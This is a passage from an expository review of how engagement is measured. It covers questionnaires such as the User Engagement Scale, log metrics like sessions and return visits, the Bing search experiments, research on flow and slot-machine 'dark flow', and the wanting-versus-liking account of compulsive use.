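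Other comparisons have had mixed results. O'Brien and Cairns report that in Wiebe and colleagues' study, the UES and a flow questionnaire together predicted the highest level players reached in a video game, but explained only 11% of the variance. Arguello and colleagues found no difference in UES scores between search interfaces, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, differences appeared once Arguello's team accounted for which interface people preferred.

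A sound questionnaire can agree only weakly with a log. Convergent validity requires two measures of the same construct to agree, and finding a page attractive need not make someone click faster. Comparing the UES total with session length is therefore a poor test. Focused attention scores should agree with other signs of attention, such as where a person is looking, and it would be more worrying if they didn't.

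Signals from the body are also hard to interpret, because frustration and engagement can both raise arousal. Edwards measured the electrical activity of people's skin while they searched, delaying some results to frustrate them, and compared the readings with other measures. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar work that combined facial expressions with questionnaires. If researchers need people's answers to interpret a sensor's readings, they can't yet use those readings as an independent check on the answers.

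The answers also depend on how and when researchers ask. The bookseller's customers might be recalling a purchase from three months earlier, while people in laboratory studies usually answer within minutes. Asking during the session would rely less on memory but interrupt the absorption that the scale is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which people rated their experience more favourably when they answered on a computer. They also warn that a preceding task, such as a memory test, can affect the answers.

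### New systems, old statements

The scale has had mixed results outside shopping. O'Brien and Toms (2010), in *Is there a Universal Instrument for Measuring Interactive Information Retrieval?*, gave it to 90 students who had searched recorded presentations in a laboratory. O'Brien and Toms had to drop 12 of the 31 statements, including all three about felt involvement, and the usability statements split into two groups, frustration and effort. Some statements do not suit experiments. People carrying out a researcher's task may have no plan of their own, so they have little basis for saying whether the experience went as they had planned.

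A German translation of the scale did better. Holdener, Gut and Angerer (2020), in *Applicability of the User Engagement Scale to Mobile Health*, surveyed 73 users of Ada, a health app that asks about symptoms in a chat. They dropped 5 of the 30 statements and found the expected four factors, except that "I felt involved in this experience" moved from reward to focused attention. The result is encouraging but tentative, because 73 people is a small sample for sorting 30 statements.

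More recent studies have applied the scale to chatbots and other AI systems, and rewording it can change what people are judging. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) asked people about chatbots designed as clones of themselves, and the statement about an attractive application became "The chatbot was attractive." A respondent could take this to be about the screen, the chatbot's personality or its resemblance to her. The study also used a second questionnaire with "engagement" in its name, but its questions are about whether the chatbot helps and motivates people to improve their mental well-being, which is closer to usefulness than most of the UES.

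Researchers also report the scores in different ways. In 2025, *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety* gave the share of people who agreed or disagreed on each subscale, while *A feasibility study evaluating the usability and acceptability* averaged all 12 answers about an exercise app. *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025), on virtual patients for training doctors, gave usability as 1.67 on a reverse scale. That looks poor beside its 4.83 for reward, but it becomes 4.33 once reversed. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) converted UES scores to a range of 0 to 100, which its separate usability questionnaire also used, but sharing a range does not establish that 70 on one is as good as 70 on the other.

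In *Cognibit* (2026), a study of a game in which players capture territory by walking, the researchers instead interviewed 20 players first and then checked which of the 12 short-form statements matched what the players had said. Nine did, and nobody had mentioned how the app looked. The researchers took this as a sign that the players' experience agreed with the behavioural data, but matching remarks to a questionnaire cannot show that, because it does not use the behavioural data. One remark counted under focused attention came from a player who described being "obsessed with conquering territories, walking until 2 AM". The player had clearly been absorbed, but may have been proud of the late night or sorry about it.

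## What do engagement metrics count, from a single visit to long-term loyalty?

A questionnaire usually reaches a few hundred people once, while a log covers everyone who uses a service for as long as they use it. Lalmas and colleagues group log metrics by how much use they span. Some describe a single visit, or *session*. Others describe a person's pattern of sessions over weeks or months, or their use of several sites with the same owner.

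Sessions have no natural boundaries, so engineers need a rule for when one ends. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a session ended after 30 minutes without activity, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Suppose a man looks up how to change a washer, spends 35 minutes under the sink and then looks up the last step again. Under Bing's rule, he has had two sessions, but he would have had one if he had returned after 25 minutes.

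*14 Years of Self-Tracking Technology for mHealth* (2021), a review of research on devices such as activity trackers, divides metrics within a session into three groups. *Involvement* metrics include the session's length and the number of screens viewed. *Interaction* metrics record responses, such as how many notifications a person accepts and how quickly. *Contribution* metrics count what the person adds, such as posts. Most of the articles in the review instead used totals across sessions, typically how long people wore the tracker. Wear time is an odd measure of engagement, since a person can wear a tracker all day without looking at it.

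Metrics across sessions measure how often people come back and how long they stay away. Miquel Ribé notes that these are also called "loyalty", "retention" or "survival", depending on the product.

### One person's month

Suppose the viewer with the dripping tap opens the video app six times in 30 days: on the evenings of days 1, 2 and 9, on the morning and evening of day 16, and on the evening of day 30. Her sessions last 50, 4, 6, 10, 8 and 12 minutes.

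| Metric | Calculation | Her month |
|---|---|---|
| Time per visit (involvement) | Total minutes ÷ visits | 90 ÷ 6 = 15 minutes |
| Videos per visit (involvement) | Videos played ÷ visits | 30 ÷ 6 = 5 |
| Click-through rate (interaction) | Recommendations clicked ÷ recommendations shown | 12 ÷ 240 = 5% |
| Contributions | Comments, ratings and uploads | 1 comment |
| Active days | Days with at least one visit | 5 |
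| Return visits | Visits after the first | 5 |
| Absence time | Average gap between one visit and the next | (1 + 7 + 6.5 + 0.5 + 14) ÷ 5 = 5.8 days |

Her visits average 15 minutes, but only 8 without the first evening. She played 30 videos but clicked on only 12 recommendations. The table doesn't show how many of the others she searched for and how many autoplay started.

Other metrics only make sense for a group. If 1,000 people use the app one week and 400 of them use it the next, the weekly *return rate* is 40%. (Some researchers use the same name for the number of times one person comes back.) *Lifetime value* is the total a company expects to earn from a customer before she leaves. If the app earns $0.50 a month from each user and 10% of users leave every month, the average user stays for 10 months and is worth $5. Suppose a redesign raises monthly earnings per user by 30%, to $0.65,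 but 15% of users now leave each month. The average stay falls to 6.7 months and lifetime value to $4.33, so the company can expect to earn less from each user even though the redesign raised monthly earnings at first.

### Errors in the count

These numbers can be wrong even as records of behaviour. In one Microsoft experiment, extra code that ran whenever somebody clicked on a search result slowed people down slightly, yet the log showed more clicks. Kohavi and colleagues explain that most sites record a click by having the browser request an invisible one-pixel image from a server. If the browser moves to the next page before the request gets through, the click may go unrecorded. A short delay gives more requests time to arrive, so the count can rise even if nobody clicks more often.

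Time is harder to record than clicks. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) proposes two corrections based on how long a page is open. The first is roughly the share of that time when the page is in front, and the second is roughly the share when the person is doing something in the browser. Both change the ranking of popular websites considerably. Social networks do well on the second, while YouTube scores lowest, presumably because people sit back and watch or leave music playing. The corrections remove some idle time, but they also penalise services that people use without interacting with the browser. An online radio station in a background tab would score badly on both, even though it is doing what its listener wants. *From site to inter-site user engagement* (Lehmann, 2015) also found that people multitask online, and that this changes how the metrics should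 be interpreted.

Even an accurate time would be weak evidence of how engaged people felt. *Using Interaction Data to Predict Engagement with Interactive Media* (2021) compared logs with self-reported engagement scores for 500 people who used an interactive programme. Session length had the strongest correlation of any metric, at 0.32, which means that rankings of people by session length and by engagement shared only about a tenth of their variance. Someone who knew only how often people had moved between parts of the story could tell a person in the high-scoring half from one in the low-scoring half about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

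### Different services, different patterns

A weather site and a tax site could both be excellent and have almost opposite usage logs. People might check the weather for twenty seconds every morning and spend three hours on their taxes once a year. The tax site would rank far higher on minutes per visit but lower on active days.

In *Models of user engagement* (2012), Lehmann, Lalmas and colleagues analysed a number of online services using metrics of popularity (such as how many people visit), activity (what people do during a visit, such as how long they stay) and loyalty (how regularly they come back). They looked for typical combinations of high and low values, which they called models of engagement. They concluded that no fixed set of metrics suits every service, because engagement depends on what the service is for. For example, low activity might be a sign of efficiency in one service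 but a fault in another.

Their models also take account of types of user and of changes over time. An invented example of two news sites shows why types matter. Each site has 1,000 readers, who visit on an average of 5 days a month. At the first site, every reader comes on 5 days. At the second, 800 readers come on one day and 200 come on 21 days. If the first site loses 100 readers, it loses 500 of its 5,000 active days. If the second loses 100 of the readers who come on 21 days, it loses 2,100. The average is the same for both sites, although no reader at the second comes on 5 days.

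Engagement is also harder to measure when people move between a large company's sites. A reader might spend one minute on a portal's front page, then follow a link to its sports site and spend 12 minutes there. An analyst who looked only at the front page would find little engagement, even though the page led the reader to the sports site. *Measuring inter-site engagement* (Yom-Tov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2013) studied this sort of movement in 19.4 million sessions on 50 Yahoo sites. *Networked user engagement* (Lehmann, Lalmas and colleagues, 2013) treated 728 Yahoo services as a network, with the traffic between them as links. Measuring engagement across sites can prevent one site from getting credit for keeping people who would have been better off at another. It still counts only visits and time within one company, so it doesn't record when a reader finds what she needs on a competitor's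 site.

### Longer visits, fewer visits

Metrics from the same log can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the video app tests autoplay by switching it on for half of its users, chosen at random, for a month:

| | Without autoplay | With autoplay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per visit | 10 | 16 | +60% |
| Visits per user | 12 | 9 | −25% |
| Total minutes per user | 120 | 144 | +20% |

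A team will keep autoplay if it judges by minutes per visit or total minutes, but remove it if it judges by visits. At 16 minutes a visit, the total stays above 120 minutes only if people make more than 7.5 visits a month. If visits fall to 7 in the second month, the total drops to 112, and a team judging by total minutes would remove autoplay too.

These results don't show whether users are better off. Users may be coming back less because they regret their late evenings, or because they now watch in one sitting what they used to spread over two, and either would produce the same table. A longer test might help a little, since regret could keep reducing visits while the effect of a schedule change should level off. But it would be better for the team to ask some of the people who stopped coming why they did.

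### The search engine that got worse and earned more

A bug in a Bing experiment gave some users very poor search results, and the number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company that treated these short-term increases as success would deliberately make its search results worse.

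People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which produced more queries. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements had not got worse and so looked more relevant beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

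Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A query that someone repeats within half an hour counts once. Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. If people then become discouraged and have only 9 sessions each, the total falls to 19,800, slightly lower than before the bug.

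The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall may mean that people found their answers faster or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if people complete their tasks, and tasks are hard to identify in a log. That leaves sessions per user, which became a key component of the criterion Bing used to judge experiments, because satisfied users are expected to come more often.

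Counting sessions was a clear improvement on counting queries, because poor results no longer raise the score just by making people repeat their queries. But the count still depends on the 30-minute rule. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session, just like someone who returns with a new question because the last answer was good.

### Is coming back a sign of satisfaction?

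Loyalty is related to endurability, the part of O'Brien and Toms's questionnaire about whether an experience was worthwhile. A person would be glad to repeat an experience that endures in this sense, so it should lead her to return. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) instead uses "endurability" for how long engagement lasts within a session, and "loyalty" for what happens between sessions. The tap viewer's first evening had plenty of endurability by the 2022 definition, but little by the questionnaire's if she felt at 11:50 that the session had not been worthwhile.

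Loyalty is arguably a better measure of satisfaction than time spent. Minutes add up by default once a video is playing, but users usually have to decide to open the app again. By then they have seen how the last session turned out, and have had time to think about it and a chance to use something else. If they are dissatisfied, they can easily stay away.

There is modest evidence that people return to a search engine more often when it satisfies them. In *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2011) followed a large group of search engine users over time. Among users with stable habits, recent changes in the rate of satisfaction correlated moderately with changes in how often they returned. Among the others, the two rose and fell together. But Hu and colleagues inferred satisfaction from the same logs that recorded the return visits, which weakens the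 evidence. Later work building on theirs counts a query as successful if the person clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds.

Hu and colleagues also found that some effects were stronger for a smaller search engine than for the market leader. Habit or a lack of obvious alternatives could have kept the leader's users coming back after bad searches. People who had gone out of their way to use a less popular engine may have been readier to leave it. But the two engines probably attracted different people, which could also explain the difference.

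A correlation cannot show whether bad results drive people away. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) tested this by deliberately making search results worse, as the Bing bug had done by accident. For 47 days, they gave an older ranking algorithm to a random half of 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine. For the query "yahoo email", for example, the page people wanted was no longer at the top.

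Users with the worse algorithm had to make more effort from the first day, when they made 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 for other users, and fewer of their queries succeeded. Sessions per user, the metric that Kohavi and colleagues preferred, rose for the first three days, so stopping the experiment then would have made the worse algorithm look better on this metric too. Sessions per user then began to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant until almost two weeks into the experiment.

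The overall effect on loyalty was tiny. Users with the worse algorithm were active on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, and were no more likely to abandon the search engine. This was partly because the first few results often stayed the same, so the change made little difference to most searches. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of the badly affected queries after the third week. Among those with the worse algorithm, daily sessions fell by about 5% in the first few days compared with the other group, and by as much as 20% at the worst point.

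These people also changed what they searched for. Before the bad results, about 40% of their queries were *navigational*, meaning that they were looking for a particular site, such as Facebook. By day 40, 64% were. Song and colleagues think that people had lost confidence in the search engine and were taking harder questions elsewhere. The log did not record where they went, but the explanation fits the figures. It also suggests a problem with treating loyalty as satisfaction, since a person who uses a search engine every day only to reach Facebook can have as many sessions as one who trusts it with questions about her health.

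Song and colleagues then tried to predict whether a person would have more or fewer sessions the following week. Predictions based on the person's earlier session counts were close to random guessing. A model with 60 features was right 72% of the time, relying mostly on clicks, query counts and session length. So signs that people were struggling appeared well before they stopped coming, which is a reason to record both those signs and return visits.

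Absence time has a similar record. Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues, in *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*, compared it with experts' verdicts on 21 search engine experiments, which the experts had judged using many other metrics. The two agreed in 14 cases. If each verdict was either "better" or "worse", coin tosses would match at least 14 of them about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that people tended to return sooner after sessions with more queries and more clicks. That might mean that active searchers are keen users, but the Bing bug also produced more queries and clicks, and people who haven't found their answer have a good reason to come back soon.

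People return for many reasons besides satisfaction. An employee opens her company's expenses system every month because it is the only way to get her money back. In the system's log, a year of these visits would look like perfect loyalty, even if she resented each one. A photographer with ten years of pictures on one site may dislike it but stay because moving them would take a week. Habit or compulsion can also bring people back before they have thought about whether they want to be there.

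Leaving is also ambiguous. In *Why Searchers Switch*, Guo, White and colleagues (2011) list several reasons people change search engines mid-session, including dissatisfaction, wanting to check an answer, wanting to cover a topic more broadly, and switching by accident. A service can also lose visits by being useful. If the repair video helps a viewer fix a dripping tap, the viewer has no need to look it up again.

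Return visits are therefore most informative about satisfaction when people have a recurring need and can easily go elsewhere, as with recipes or news. Even then, a service has to separate satisfaction from the other reasons people return, which some researchers have tried to do with statistical models.

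## Does being absorbed in something mean enjoying it?

Someone who keeps returning to a service is probably giving it some attention but may not be enjoying it. People notice a smoke alarm without enjoying it. Psychologists call attention *exogenous* when something outside a person captures it and *endogenous* when she directs it herself, as a viewer with a dripping tap does while waiting for a tutorial to reach the washer. Most absorbing activities involve both. A person may choose a film and then find that loud music and quick cuts keep her watching through scenes she doesn't care about. In a video feed, every clip begins with new movement and sound, which can catch the attention of someone who was about to leave.

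Researchers have studied deep attention under several names, including flow, cognitive absorption, immersion and dissociation. Some of their definitions include enjoyment, so a link between absorption and enjoyment may partly result from how absorption was defined.

### Flow

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wanted to explain why people put effort into activities such as chess and rock climbing without outside reward. His answer was *flow*, which he describes in *If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?* (1999) as an experience "so engrossing and enjoyable" that it is worth having for its own sake.

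*A Scoping Review of Flow Research* lists nine characteristics of flow. A climber in flow, for example, has a clear goal, knows at once whether each move has worked, and finds the route challenging but within her ability. She concentrates fully and feels in control. She moves without watching herself move, stops worrying about how she looks, and finds that time seems to speed up or slow down. The ninth is that she finds climbing rewarding in itself.

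Csikszentmihalyi originally proposed that flow occurs when challenge matches skill, so an easy task could in principle produce flow in someone with little skill. Later versions of the theory require both challenge and skill to be high.

To study flow in daily life, researchers use *experience sampling*, which means contacting people at random moments and asking what they are doing and how they feel. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, used this method to follow 78 workers for a week. They counted a moment as flow if challenge and skill were both high, and the great majority of these moments came at work. Flow affected how people rated their experience more than being at work or at leisure did, except in ratings of relaxation and motivation. They identified flow from challenge and skill alone, so its link with better experience was a finding rather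 than part of the definition.

Challenge may matter less than the theory implies. Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study* describes earlier research in which people who felt more skilled enjoyed an activity more, but how challenging they found it made no difference. *Measuring Optimal Reading Experiences*, which tests a questionnaire on flow in reading, found that overall flow was highest when challenge and skill were balanced. Absorption scores showed no detectable pattern of this kind, so readers can apparently be absorbed in a book they find very easy.

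### Software and games

Agarwal and Karahanna adapted the idea of flow to software in *Time Flies When You're Having Fun* (2000). They defined *cognitive absorption* as a state of deep involvement with software that has five dimensions: losing track of time, focused immersion, heightened enjoyment, a sense of control, and curiosity. When they surveyed students about the web, those who scored higher on cognitive absorption thought it easier to use and more useful, and these beliefs predicted whether they intended to keep using it. Agarwal and Karahanna suggested that people who notice themselves spending a lot of time on something may conclude that it must be useful. If so, absorption can raise people's ratings of a system's usefulness even when the system hasn't helped them more.

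Games researchers speak of *immersion*. *The development and validation of the Immersion Experience Questionnaire Short Form (IEQ-SF)* (Cutting, Aung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brown and Cairns interviewed players in 2004 and found that they commonly described forgetting they were playing a game and feeling "in" it. In 2008 Jennett and colleagues linked immersion to worse performance on demanding tasks outside the game. They also produced the most widely used immersion questionnaire, which has 31 statements. They based it on 244 responses, only 5.7% of them from women.

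Cutting and colleagues reanalysed the questionnaire with 3,539 responses from people who had played 669 games. They found three factors, involvement, real-world dissociation and challenge, and chose 11 statements for a short form. One of the four involvement statements is "I enjoyed playing the game." In the first half of the data, it had a loading of 0.85 on involvement and −0.12 on real-world dissociation. So players who enjoyed a game also tended to feel focused and motivated, but forgetting the outside world had almost no further connection with enjoyment.

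Flow, cognitive absorption and immersion therefore all include enjoyment, either in the definition or in the score. Suppose the five dimensions of cognitive absorption were unrelated to one another and varied equally between people. A total that weighted them equally would still correlate with enjoyment at 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of 5), because enjoyment is a fifth of the total. With 11 unrelated statements, the total would correlate with any one of them at 0.30. In practice the parts tend to rise and fall together, but a correlation between the total and enjoyment can't show how much of the link is real and how much comes from counting enjoyment in the total.

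A fairer test needs a measure of absorption that excludes enjoyment, such as the focused-attention part of the User Engagement Scale. Gambling researchers have used another such measure.

### Absorbed at the slot machine

Some slot-machine players describe a "zone" in which everything except the game disappears. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) calls this *dark flow*, because it resembles flow but can lead players to spend more time and money than they meant to. The researchers measured it with five statements, such as "I forgot everything around me" and "I lost track of time", none of which mentions pleasure. They measured positive feelings with five other statements, such as "I enjoyed it".

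Regular players at a casino in Ontario played 250 spins on each of two simulated games. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back about 92% of the money bet. In one, players bet on a single line, and 13 spins won. In the other, they bet on 20 lines at once, and 33 spins won. Another 49 spins were *losses disguised as wins*, in which the machine played its winning sounds and animations but returned less than the bet, for example 15 of the 20 cents. The 20-line game therefore played winning sounds and animations on 82 spins, compared with 13 in the single-line game.

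Among the 136 players whose results the researchers used, dark flow in the 20-line game correlated at 0.57 with the severity of gambling problems and at 0.51 with depression. Positive feelings correlated at only 0.09 with gambling problems. If absorption were just another name for enjoyment, the two should have had much the same relation to problem gambling. (The researchers deliberately recruited many problem gamblers, so the correlations might be different among ordinary players.)

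*Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling* (Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) found that problem gamblers can enjoy being absorbed in a game. Among 129 regular players, dark flow and positive feelings correlated at 0.63. The two are not correlated by definition, though the correlation may be somewhat inflated because players reported both in the same questionnaire. Dixon and colleagues think the pleasure is partly relief, because a depressed person's mind may often drift to painful thoughts, and the machine's frequent sounds and lights keep their attention on the game. Players who pressed the spin button harder after bigger wins also tended to enjoy the session more, but they did not have worse gambling problems. Enjoying the wins may therefore be a different experience from enjoying the escape, even if people describe both as fun.

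In the same study, gambling problems correlated at 0.25 with dark flow and −0.04 with positive feelings. The three correlations imply that among equally absorbed players, those with worse problems enjoyed themselves less (a correlation of about −0.26). *Nonlinear association between gambling severity and retrospective gambling-related emotions* (2026) similarly reports that people's positive feelings about gambling clearly outweighed their negative ones at lower levels of severity, but that the difference was not statistically significant among problem gamblers.

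These correlations don't show what happens to enjoyment when a game becomes more absorbing. In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021) had 110 gamblers play similar 20-line and single-line games, and interrupted them every 50 spins to ask what they were thinking about. In the first game each person played, those with 20 lines were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of the six interruptions, compared with 3.3 for those with one line. Dark flow was slightly higher with 20 lines, at 1.42 against 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4. Positive feelings were almost the same, at 1.89 with 20 lines and 1.87 with one.

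Playing 20 lines did seem to reduce negative feelings, which scored 0.80, compared with 1.16 for one line. But one of the four statements in that measure is "I thought about other things", so a player whose mind stayed on the game would score lower even if her mood were no better. In the 2017 experiment, which didn't interrupt play, players reported more positive feelings with 20 lines (1.92) than with one (1.69). Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that stopping people every 50 spins probably broke their flow, so it remains unclear whether being absorbed in the game means enjoying it.

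Some evidence of absorption also comes from measures other than players' own reports. *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks* (2017) tested whether people could detect targets away from the centre of their vision while they played. Among experienced players, those with higher problem-gambling scores did worse. A bodily measure of calm fell during play in both groups tested, but the drop was unrelated to how immersed people felt. The attention test looks like a better sign of immersion than the bodily measure, but it can't show whether an immersed player is enjoying the game.

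### Scrolling without paying attention

In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Baughan, Zhang and colleagues studied absorption on social media using Chirp, an app they built for reading Twitter. They describe this absorption as *normative dissociation*, an everyday state in which attention narrows so far that people lose some self-awareness and sense of control. They also call it "total cognitive absorption", but unlike Agarwal and Karahanna's concept, it doesn't require enjoyment.

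Forty-three people in the United States used an app called Chirp for four weeks. After three minutes of use, and every 15 minutes after that, the app asked whether they were using it without really paying attention to what they were doing. Eighteen people agreed at least once, 58 times in all. Most answers were well towards "disagree", though the first question may have come too early to catch people whose attention drifted later. In interviews with 11 of the more regular users, seven described dissociating on social media. The interviewers had asked directly about mindless use, which probably helped people think of examples.

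The interviews group together two different states. In one, a person is so caught up in a thread that she stops hearing her partner. In the other, a person keeps scrolling while her mind is elsewhere. One participant compared the second state to driving and suddenly realising that they had forgotten about driving. Only the first person is paying attention to the feed, but a log would record both as reading. The app's question fits the second state better, since someone gripped by an argument would probably say she was paying attention.

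Baughan and colleagues found no detectable relation between the time people spent in the app and their answers to this question. This is evidence against using minutes to measure attention, but it is not decisive, because the researchers averaged each person's answers over a day and so could not match individual answers to sessions.

People also judged these episodes differently. One participant thought that half an hour of tweets could be like half an hour with a book, because real people were behind them. Another enjoyed YouTube over coffee after lunch, but relied on a calendar alert to stop. Others felt they had wasted their time, and some were angry about it. Baughan and colleagues distinguish flow, which leaves people feeling affirmed, from "zone" states, which leave them depleted. The distinction depends heavily on how people feel afterwards. A gambler who enjoys two hours at a machine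 might describe them as flow until she sees how much she has lost, and as the zone after that.

Poor memory makes these judgements harder to interpret. Someone who can't recall what she read may infer that she got nothing from it, but she could have enjoyed it at the time, just as people laugh at jokes they later forget.

### Do feeds produce flow?

Watching a feed takes very little skill, which makes it hard to describe as flow. Low skill and low challenge count as balanced in Csikszentmihalyi's first model, but in his later model flow can't occur when both are low. A feed also gives the viewer no particular goal, so there is little to get feedback on.

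A climber in flow also feels in control of what she is doing, while people who dissociate feel less in control. One of Baughan and colleagues' interviewees described an "endless battle" between self-control and Twitter's design. Passive scrolling therefore looks more like dissociation than flow, though people can use the same app in other ways. For example, the viewer would have had a goal, feedback and a test of her skill if she had taken the tap apart as the tutorial played.

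Recent research on short videos often keeps the word "flow" but changes the definition. *Scrolling to apathy?* (2026), a study of Chinese university students, accepts that watching short videos does not meet the classical conditions for flow, and defines "short-video flow" as a positive experience with focused attention, enjoyment and a distorted sense of time. This state may be real and common, but enjoyment is again part of the definition, so any link found between it and satisfaction would partly follow from the definition. The name also suggests some of the benefits of mastering a difficult skill, which nothing in the definition supports.

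*How do AI micro-dramas lead to addictive use among older adults?* (2026) instead says that flow becomes more likely when content provides clear goals, immediate feedback and moderate challenge. Following a complicated plot might be moderately challenging, but it is hard to see what would be challenging about a series of unrelated clips. The study also cites findings that people who report more flow while watching short videos show more signs of addictive use. The gambling results are similar, and in both cases it is unclear what causes what. *Psychological Well-Being and Short Video Flow in Adolescents* (2026) points out that people who already feel bad may go online for relief.

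### Losing track of time

Flow, cognitive absorption, dark flow and dissociation all involve losing track of time, so losing track of time might be a sign of any of them. *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* (Jiang, Yan and Yang, 2025) tested whether short videos distort people's sense of time more than reading does. In random order, 56 students watched videos from their own accounts and read popular-science articles. Each task lasted 5 minutes 23 seconds for half the students and 16 minutes 9 seconds for the others. The students weren't told until after both tasks that they would have to estimate how long each had taken.

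Students estimated the time no less accurately for videos than for articles, and those with more problematic viewing habits did not misjudge it more than others. This is weak evidence against the idea that short videos are especially likely to distort people's sense of time. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, and the researchers had picked popular articles that students might find interesting. Sixteen minutes in a laboratory is also very different from an evening of watching videos in bed.

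The two main explanations of how people judge time make different predictions about feeds. On the attention account, a person whose mind is on the videos has less attention left for tracking time, so it seems to pass quickly. On the memory account, she judges afterwards how long something took by how many changes she remembers, so a session with thirty different clips should seem long. If both are right, a session could seem to pass quickly while she is watching and still seem long when she looks back. If she remembers almost nothing, it may seem short on both accounts.

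Suppose the tap viewer guesses at midnight that she has been watching for 30 minutes, when it has been 50. Her guess suggests that she wasn't thinking about the time, but she may have been enthralled by the videos, worrying about work, or half asleep. A full-screen video may also have hidden her phone's clock. Interrupting her to see whether she minds wouldn't show whether she was enjoying herself either, because people sometimes want to continue things they have stopped enjoying.

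## Can people want something more while liking it less?

Psychologists call the pull a person feels towards a reward *wanting*, and the pleasure of getting it *liking*. The two usually go together, since people tend to pursue what they enjoy. The dominant theory of the 1980s explained both with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. It held that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how experiments with rats changed their minds about this theory.

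### Rats that liked sugar but did not eat

Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as monkeys, apes and human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but the drugs made no difference. In other rats, they destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions thought to matter for reward. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. The rats could also learn to dislike the taste, so their expressions were more than a fixed reflex to sugar.

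Stimulating the dopamine system made the rats want food more. They pursued and ate more of it, but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

A rat's expression might not reflect conscious pleasure, but some evidence from people also suggests that dopamine affects wanting rather than liking. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. Suppressing dopamine in other people reduces how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Robinson and Berridge complain that prominent addiction researchers still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure, as the older view held.

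### How wanting could grow

Robinson and Berridge published their *incentive-sensitisation theory* of addiction in 1993. *Sensitisation* is the opposite of tolerance and means that a drug has a larger effect after repeated use. According to the theory, repeated but intermittent drug use sensitises the dopamine system in vulnerable people, and the change can last for months or years after they stop. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, these people want the drug more over time, even if their enjoyment of it stays the same or declines. They feel this wanting in bursts, mostly when something reminds them of the drug, and stress can make it stronger.

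If social media or chatbots worked the same way, the heaviest users should report much more wanting than light users, but no more liking. A logo or notification should trigger the wanting, which should persist long after someone deletes the app. The theory doesn't predict this for everyone. Robinson and Berridge note that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many drug users may never develop strong sensitisation.

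The older *opponent-process theory* also predicts that people will keep using something they enjoy less. According to this theory, every pleasure from a drug provokes an unpleasant reaction, which grows with repetition until people take the drug mainly to avoid feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people do this but argue that it can't be the main cause of addiction. Cocaine withdrawal can be mild and brief, for example, and people often relapse long after any withdrawal has ended.

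### Choosing, experiencing and remembering

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction between three kinds of what economists call utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, and *remembered utility* is how good the person later judges the whole episode was. Economists usually infer utility from choices, so they measure decision utility.

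Kahneman and his colleagues found that people's memories of an episode depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end, and little on how long it lasted. Suppose the viewer with the dripping tap had rated her pleasure every ten minutes, on a scale from −5 to 5, as 4, 3, 1, 0 and −1. Her total would be 7, the same as if she had stopped after 20 minutes. But the average of her best and last scores would have fallen from 3.5 at 20 minutes to 1.5 at 50. The last half hour added nothing to her total pleasure and probably left her with a worse memory of the evening. A service that assumed people value whatever they keep watching would still conclude that she had valued all 50 minutes.

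Sensitised wanting can make decision utility exceed experienced utility, but so can a simple mistake. The viewer may have let the next clip play because she wrongly expected to enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge make the stronger claim that people with an addiction can feel an intense urge for a drug even when they don't expect to like it much.

### Urges to check

In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) looked for this pattern among 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. Two of their three surveys, which together covered 240 people, included four statements about urges to use social networks and four about enjoying them.

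Wanting correlated at 0.57 with how often people checked their main account and at 0.63 with problematic use, such as giving up other activities. The correlations for liking were 0.02 and −0.04. After Ihssen and Wadsley controlled for liking, wanting explained a further 33% of the variance in checking and 43% of the variance in problematic use.

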